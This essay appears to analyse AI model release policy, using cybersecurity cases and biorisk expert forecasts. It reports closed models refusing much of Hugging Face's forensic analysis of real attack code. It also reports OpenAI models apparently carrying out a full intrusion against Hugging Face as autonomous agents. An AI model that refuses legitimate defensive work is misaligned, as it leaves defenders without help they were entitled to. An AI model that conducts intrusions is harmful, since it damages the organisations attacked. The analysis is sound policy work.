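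But encryption is a far more defensive technology than AI. Encrypting messages makes a criminal harder to catch but no better at breaking into a hospital's network, whereas an AI model can help with the break-in. The episode is good evidence that officials can underestimate how much honest people need a technology, but weak evidence about what happens when everyone gains access to a new means of attack.

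Automated bug-finding tools are a closer match, because attackers can use them too. For years, fuzzers have searched for flaws at a scale no person could match. So have symbolic execution engines, which work out what input would trigger each path through a program's code. Developers published both kinds of tool freely. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the tools became mainly defensive because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test and a security industry that funded the work. They admit that the internet's earlier security crises were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action to improve security might have reduced the damage.

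A fuzzer typically finds an input that makes a program crash. Someone then has to work out whether the crash is exploitable and write the exploit, and few people have that skill. AI is removing the protection this shortage provides, since tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. Defenders also had years to get used to fuzzers, while new AI models arrive every few months. Because no government restricted fuzzers, nobody can tell whether a short delay would have prevented any harm.

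### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to organizations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model to the public. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts twelve major technology companies among the partners at launch and about 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries, that joined later. Anthropic's progress report from late May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives a figure of about 50 partners, including Cloudflare, Cisco and at least one bank.

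In about a month the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which much of the internet relies on and volunteers often maintain. Most of the flaws it found there still had to be checked, reported or fixed.

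| Stage, as of May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported 175 of the flaws without checking them first, because some maintainers wanted reports straight away. Others asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix.

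Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. This was counted early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, so it understates how many they eventually fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a lower figure of about 6% (97 patches for 1,596 reports to 281 projects), apparently because it includes less serious flaws.

Companies that found flaws in their own code repaired them much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool used a model already on general sale to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers.

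Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a fantastic public relations move, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. However, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, which is evidence of unusual skill, at least in attacking. Schneier's objection about secrecy is stronger. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and judged AI very useful for discovering flaws, but it found many discrepancies in the data, which make it hard for outsiders to tell how much the project has repaired.

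Glasswing combines restriction with defense. Anthropic kept the model from the public because, it said, no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and it used the delay to help defenders fix vulnerabilities the model could find. If it had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as Mozilla. The delay is an example of Toner's adaptation buffer, and it lasted about five months, until anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had comparable ability.

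In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that the owners of important software may have needed only a few weeks' lead. They do not expect this to work for biological threats, where defenses take much longer to prepare.

The same events show how restriction can hurt defenders. Anthropic decided who could use the model, so most hospitals and small companies had to wait. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the White House stalled a wider rollout to more firms, partly because it worried about a shortage of computing power. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 stayed in force until the end of the month. This partly supports the industry letter's warning about premature restrictions, since a rule that keeps a model from attackers can also take it from people using it to fix software. The problem is easier to avoid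 with a closed model, because its developer can give access only to defenders.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside security audit found one of PHP's most serious flaws in 2024. PHP's engineers could not agree on a fix because the options risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on someone else's server, so work on the fix kept stalling.

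In 2026, researchers using AI found two related flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. A researcher at the security company Calif reported them on August 11, and OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes the BBC's cyber correspondent Joe Tidy, who credits OpenAI's most advanced models with making the attack practical.

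PHP's developers spent ten weeks preparing a security fix. They shared it in secret with big web hosts and software distributors so they could protect a large part of the web quickly. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is common in software security. It restricts publication only until the defense is ready.

The flaws stayed secret for most of that time. On October 17 Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Rumors spread on social media two days later, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies kept circulating. The PHP project warned the public on October 20, a day earlier than planned. That evening, about 16 hours before the patch, the decoy servers described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) received a request that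 resembled an exploit. Early on October 21 the software company Chainguard published files that contained the fix. According to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, this let any attacker study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to a request for comment. The official patches came out later that day.

Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reports that before a patch was available, companies including Nintendo shut down services and several governments took sites offline. Taking a site offline protects it from this attack and is reasonable for a day, but it is a poor defense for a month because users lose access just as they would if an attacker had brought the site down.

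Security companies prepared for mass break-ins through the PHP2Shell flaws, but these had not happened by late October. By the morning of October 26, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The only confirmed break-ins were 35 on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately configured to favor the attacker. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws but later withdrew the claim.

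Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether PHP2Shell was an emergency or an overreaction. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both coordinated disclosure and luck with preventing many break-ins, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck must explain much of the prevention, since Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, and patches cannot have protected those systems. The security commentator Sanabria found that none of the publicly available exploits worked, but Calif and Trail of Bits had working ones that they kept private. Trail of Bits said its exploit worked against ordinary servers under normal conditions, so the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, which protected unpatched systems in October, may not last.

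Finding the flaws and writing a fix took far less effort than installing the fix on every server will. The PHP project supports only version 8.2 and later, while the flaws go back to version 5.4. A VirusTotal scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer receive updates. Some of those may not be vulnerable in practice, and some suppliers have adapted the fix for older versions. But InfoQ reports that on the day of the release, many operators were still working out whether they ran PHP. Sanabria points out that PHP is also in old home routers, storage devices and corporate equipment, which he considers low risk unless they are exposed to untrusted networks.

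On November 19, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Administrators who had updated promptly in October had to update again four weeks later.

The PHP case is a qualified success for giving defenders a head start. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stressed that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This seems to be right, although Amazon's October 17 observation suggests that some attackers found the flaws independently or stole the details before the patch. The defenders' lead depended partly on using the best closed models. If an equally capable open-weight model had already been available, someone else could have made the same discovery and kept it secret.

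The foundation has changed its procedures so that difficult repairs reach its leadership sooner. It is also asking companies that run on PHP to fund its security work, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). Whittaker notes that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. This is the public good problem that Nielsen described, in a field where almost every large company would benefit from paying.

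### Hugging Face and the open-weight defender

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the strongest evidence here that open weights can themselves be a defensive tool. The company reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that attackers entered through a malicious dataset that made one of its servers run their code. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

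Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it already used AI to sort through security alerts. To reconstruct the attack, it then had to give a model large amounts of real attack code. The hosted closed models rejected this code because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work.

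Hugging Face says the analysis took hours with GLM-5.2 instead of the usual days. Because the company ran the model on its own machines, the stolen credentials in the log also never left its systems. Changing what a closed model refuses to do would not provide this advantage. Hugging Face advises other organizations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not yet know that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Restricting open weights would not have prevented the attack, and it would have made the response harder if the restriction had covered GLM-5.2.

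The programmer and writer Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts security. Hugging Face is more cautious and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Anthropic had already started a program in May that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. Such programs would help more if organizations enrolled before an attack rather than during one.

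Hugging Face is only one case, and a company that hosts AI models is better placed than almost anyone to install one quickly. A school district, for example, could not do the same over a weekend. The case is good evidence against a rule that would take existing open-weight models away from defenders, but not against one that covers only future models. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's chief executive also asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defenses. That is a more specific request for defensive investment than anything in the industry letter.

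### Saxe's case against restriction

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restrictions weaken defenders. Because attackers and defenders can use the same AI abilities, he reasons, what matters is who adopts them, how, and how quickly. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check with AI before releasing it.

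He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organization with traditional methods, as companies discover when they hire people to test their security. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. Attackers already have open-weight models that are only months behind closed models and that they can modify for hacking. They are unlikely to rely on closed models, whose developers may detect and block them. On this view, restricting closed models mostly takes good tools from defenders.

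This is a persuasive argument for making closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. In his separate case for publishing American weights, Saxe concedes that stronger open-weight models would give attackers more capability where nobody can see them. He accepts this because he thinks it far more dangerous for servers throughout the democracies to run on models that China indirectly controls. He may be right, but that is a judgment about who should supply the models, and it does not show that defenders would keep up with attackers. Publishing the weights would also give up the monitoring that makes his case for closed models convincing.

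If skilled teams can already break into any system, AI would add little to the danger they pose. Most of the added danger would come from less skilled attackers, who are more numerous and may pick small, badly protected targets that experts would ignore.

Saxe wants the AI security community to concentrate on closing the gaps that let most attackers in, such as outdated software, administration pages exposed to the internet, logins without two-factor authentication, and accounts with more privileges than they need. This is good advice, and it would also help against attackers who don't use AI. But most of these gaps are old and well understood, and organizations have left them open because they lack staff, money or attention. A better model would provide only some of what they lack.

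### Patching speed and the weakest organizations

Defenders' advantages in numbers and computing power help little until they install fixes, which some do very quickly. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a program that web hosts use to manage their servers, released an update about 28 hours after confirming a serious flaw. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* reports that over 98% of servers now run an updated version. The number of internet addresses probably compromised by attackers fell from 44,000 on April 30 to about 2,000 on May 4 (webhosting.today, 2026). But attackers had been exploiting the flaw for 64 days before the update, so it came too late for many victims.

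Attackers can also be quick once a patch is public. On July 17 the developers of WordPress, the software behind many websites, released an emergency fix for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). A patch helps attackers find the flaw because they can compare the old code with the new. In the PHP case, some experts wrongly expected working exploits within an hour of the release.

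A patch shows attackers the flaw it fixes, so better bug-finding can temporarily make systems less safe at organizations that are slow to install updates. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install each update. If its suppliers begin publishing five times as many security fixes, its systems will have about five times as many publicly known flaws at any moment. To prevent that increase, the hospital would have to install updates in six days. A fivefold increase in fixes is realistic. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products to large organizations, included more than five times the usual number of patches in one release after it began using Mythos. Anthropic warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, although it expects software to be much safer afterwards.

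Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out patching, so it fits a web browser that updates itself but poorly fits a hospital scanner or a water company's control system that the operator can't easily switch off. Greig quotes a researcher at the security company Detectify who estimates that roughly half of all PHP websites run outdated versions and suspects that nobody is watching most of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this problem and describe Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants as important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for organizations that cannot afford their own, and bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. In a later announcement about widening Glasswing, Anthropic also said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patches installed.

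This slow patching is an argument against Saxe's optimism, but it also limits what restriction can achieve. A six-month delay doesn't protect a router that will never receive an update. It would help organizations that can patch but need time, probably including many hospitals and utilities. For machines that nobody can patch, the useful investments are replacing them, disconnecting them from the internet, or putting other protections in front of them, and none of these depends on which AI models are public.

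### Threat reports and what they can see

Saxe's most testable claim is that AI has not yet transformed cyberattacks. He says that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agree in their research that AI has mostly improved existing tactics, especially reconnaissance and deceiving employees. He adds that AI able to write convincing scams has been widely available for a few years without causing the crisis that supporters of restriction seem to predict.

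Later events partly support Saxe. The security company watchTowr saw attackers trying PHP exploits they had written with AI, none of which had succeeded as of October 21. The break-in at Hugging Face, within weeks of his essay, is evidence against his view, because AI agents carried out the whole intrusion against a technically capable company. Those agents ran on a frontier laboratory's models, one of them unreleased, and no criminal is known to have had anything comparable at the time. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, criminals may have agents as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol by early 2027.

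Threat reports are also least informative about attackers who use open-weight models, the group that matters most in this dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI can report only on the misuse of their own services. If Saxe is right that attackers avoid closed models because of the monitoring, these reports will miss many of them. Companies that defend networks see the attacks themselves but often cannot tell which model, if any, was used. Hugging Face had a log of the whole attack and still could not identify the model from it. A low number of reported attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones.

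## Expert forecasts of what each measure would achieve

Cybersecurity researchers can study real attacks, but no terrorist has ever started an epidemic with an infectious virus, so estimates of how well any measure would protect against such an epidemic depend heavily on expert judgment. The largest survey on the subject produced a reassuring number that readers could easily mistake for a forecast of what defense alone can achieve.

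### The survey

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute recruited some of the experts through AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks, so they may worry about AI more than the average biologist.

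Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026, in some cases with protective measures also in place. These conditional estimates let people who disagree about the speed of AI progress compare their views of the danger.

| What the experts assumed | Median risk for 2028 |
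| --- | --- |
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3% at the baseline, 12% at 1.25% a year and 4% with both kinds of measure.

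A conditional forecast differs slightly from an estimate of cause and effect. Someone who imagines a world where the major economies require synthesis screening may also imagine governments that take biosecurity seriously in other ways, so the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% could partly reflect precautions not included in the question.

The medians are also slightly odd, because the experts gave a lower risk if half of non-experts could make live virus than if there were a high score on a troubleshooting test, even though the first is much closer to a catastrophe. Perhaps they took the test score as a sign of broader AI progress, or perhaps the difference is noise. The figures are too rough to support fine comparisons.

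### What the 0.4% includes

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its main findings describes the protective measures as "anti-jailbreaking measures", which stop people from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers, and a legal requirement for synthesis screening. That description includes no restriction on publishing weights.

The fuller description later in the summary adds that frontier models must be proprietary, with closed weights. TIME also lists limits on the spread of open-weight models among the measures assumed in the 0.4% forecast. The experts therefore assumed a strict release restriction as well as better defenses, so their forecast can't show that defense alone is enough.

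It can't show that the restriction is necessary either. That would take a forecast for screening without closed weights, and the text of the summary gives a number only for the whole package. Many combinations of effects from the two measures would fit the published figures. The table below shows three made-up examples, assuming that each measure cuts the risk by the same proportion whether or not the other is in place.

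| Possibility | Screening alone | Model safeguards and closed weights alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening does most of the work | 0.45% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Both contribute equally | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.4% |
| Measures on models do most of the work | 1.1% | 0.45% | 0.4% |

Once screening is in place, the measures on models remove only 0.05 percentage points in the first case, so an opponent of restrictions would be close to right. In the last case they remove 0.7 percentage points, and the opponent would be badly wrong.

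*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a later report by a coauthor of the survey, gives one indication of what experts expect from screening. The survey also asked what share of science and engineering graduates could obtain the DNA for the 1918 influenza virus. The median expert thought that only 10% could, even without mandatory screening. Righetti gives the overall range of answers as 1% to 10%. If 1% is the estimate with mandatory screening, respondents expected screening to stop nine in ten of the graduates who would otherwise get the DNA. But a large cluster of experts thought the DNA was far easier to obtain, some of them because of private tests of the screening system.

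Separate forecasts for closed weights and for anti-jailbreaking measures would also be useful, though the two effects are hard to distinguish because anti-jailbreaking measures do little once users can remove a model's safeguards. An advocate of unrestricted release therefore cannot count the benefit of those measures while rejecting closed weights.

The restriction in the forecast may no longer be achievable. Open-weight models that outscore experts on virology questions are already public, so a new American rule would not produce the conditions the respondents had in mind. The 0.4% is therefore a poor guide to what a government could achieve today.

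### How much of the added risk the package removes

AI raises the median from 0.3% to 1.25%, an increase of 0.95 percentage points. The measures bring it down by 0.85 points, which is about 89% of the increase and 68% of the total risk. (These are differences between medians, which need not match the difference that a typical respondent would have given.)

The 89% probably overstates how much of the AI-added risk the package would remove, because it compares risk with screening to a baseline without it. Screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If it cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points after all the measures, twice as much as subtracting the original baseline suggests. To separate the two effects, the experts would have had to forecast the risk with screening but without the AI capability.

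Even a 0.4% annual risk would mean at least 400 expected deaths a year, because each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, and a large pandemic could kill many millions.

Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis which found that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They expect a similar result in the United States, and note that free screening tools have made it cheaper for manufacturers to comply. This is a strong reason to require screening, but a measure with a high return can still leave a serious risk.

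### How far to trust the forecasters

The median respondent expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so on a virology test. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the test's text-only questions.

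In a later survey, forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the Massachusetts trial before they came out.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
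| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best. Only 17 virologists responded, so this is weak evidence about virologists in general, but it is a reason not to assume that subject experts forecast accurately.

The two mistakes suggest that people underestimated how soon AI would pass expert tests and overestimated how much passing them would help a beginner. That casts doubt on the 1.5% forecast, which depends on a link between test scores and danger. The later survey adds to the doubt. It began after o3's result was public and used a broader definition of an outbreak, which also included any that did $1 trillion in damage. If the earlier conditional forecast had been right, the new median should have been around 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. The comparison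 is imperfect because the two panels were different, but it does not support TIME's headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

Learning the trial's results changed people's estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median would rise to 1.3% if a future trial found that half of the participants with AI completed the core laboratory tasks. The earlier experts gave a very close figure, 1.25%, for the case where half of non-experts could make influenza virus. This similarity is modest evidence that such answers are more than guesses.

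A median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Ten years without such an epidemic would only slightly favor the lower risk estimate, since the probability of that outcome is 97% if the true yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%. Forecasts about laboratory trials can be checked within months, but nobody has yet checked these forecasters' predictions about the effect of screening or of closed weights, and the dispute over open-weight models depends on those effects.

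### A model of lone attackers

Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, models only the risk from individuals and groups of up to five people who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. His model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would overcome practical obstacles such as screening and the police, the share who would want to do it in a given year, the chance that the release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

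In the main AI scenario, a further 10% of science and engineering graduates become able to make influenza virus, and AI also helps them plan an attack. These are Righetti's central estimates for the first four steps, with an arrow where AI changes them:

| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus | Would overcome practical obstacles | Would try, per million per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
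| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Without AI help, about 20,000 PhDs could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them did so each year, the yearly chance of an attack from this group would be 0.6%. The other two groups raise the total to about 0.8%. Righetti thinks a release has a 20% chance of killing more than 10,000 people, so the yearly risk of an epidemic that large is roughly 0.16%. His own simulations, which allow for uncertainty at every step, give a risk of 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it.

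The number of capable people rises elevenfold in the AI scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the people added belong to groups that are less likely to try. On the central estimates, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk today but only about a fifth with AI. Righetti thinks PhDs can get past screening more easily because they have believable reasons to order DNA, so customer checks should work better against the people AI would add.

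Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The model isn't independent of the larger survey either, because Righetti used the survey's answers for several steps. The two also measure different things, since the survey counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths but did not limit them to those caused by lone attackers.

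The uncertainty in Righetti's estimate is much larger than the difference between his estimate and the reviewers'. His 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. Much of this uncertainty is about how many people would want to start an epidemic, and better AI tests will not reduce it. He estimates that number from past terrorism, assassination attempts and other rare crimes.

### What defense would have to achieve in the model

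Righetti's estimates assume no new protective measures, but how strong such measures would need to be can be calculated from his model. Returning the risk from 1.0% to 0.15% requires removing about 85% of it. Because the steps in the model multiply, a cut at any step lowers the total risk by the same proportion. Screening alone could be enough if it cut the share of attackers who overcome practical obstacles to about a seventh of its present level. Three measures that each halved the risk, such as better screening, faster detection of outbreaks and cleaner indoor air, could also be enough, because together they would leave an eighth of it. In this scenario, defense could in principle cancel the effect of AI without any restriction.

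This assumes that the measures work independently, which is optimistic. Righetti notes that people who succeed at the laboratory work are likely to be unusually capable or determined, and therefore better at the other steps too. The same applies to attackers who have already beaten one defense. He also says AI might help people evade screening, so screening could become less effective at the same time as more people try to get past it.

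A defense can also work by making an attack take longer, even if it could not stop someone with unlimited patience. Righetti estimates from terrorism cases and the survey that of the people who would spend one month on a biological attack, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Roughly half give up each time the required effort doubles. A measure that doubled the time an attack takes would therefore prevent about half of the attempts, and an AI model that halved the time would cancel that effect.

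Defense is harder if AI also helps people find a new virus about as dangerous as the one behind COVID-19. In that scenario, Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, compared with 2,000 without AI. Returning to today's level would mean preventing about 96% of those deaths, and screening for known dangerous sequences might miss a new one.

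Besides defense, Righetti recommends targeted measures such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, blocking dangerous requests and controlling access to models. He compares these to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) in January also favored combining safeguards and access controls on models with synthesis screening. They thought this could already reduce the risk meaningfully, although they were uncertain how much AI helps an attacker.
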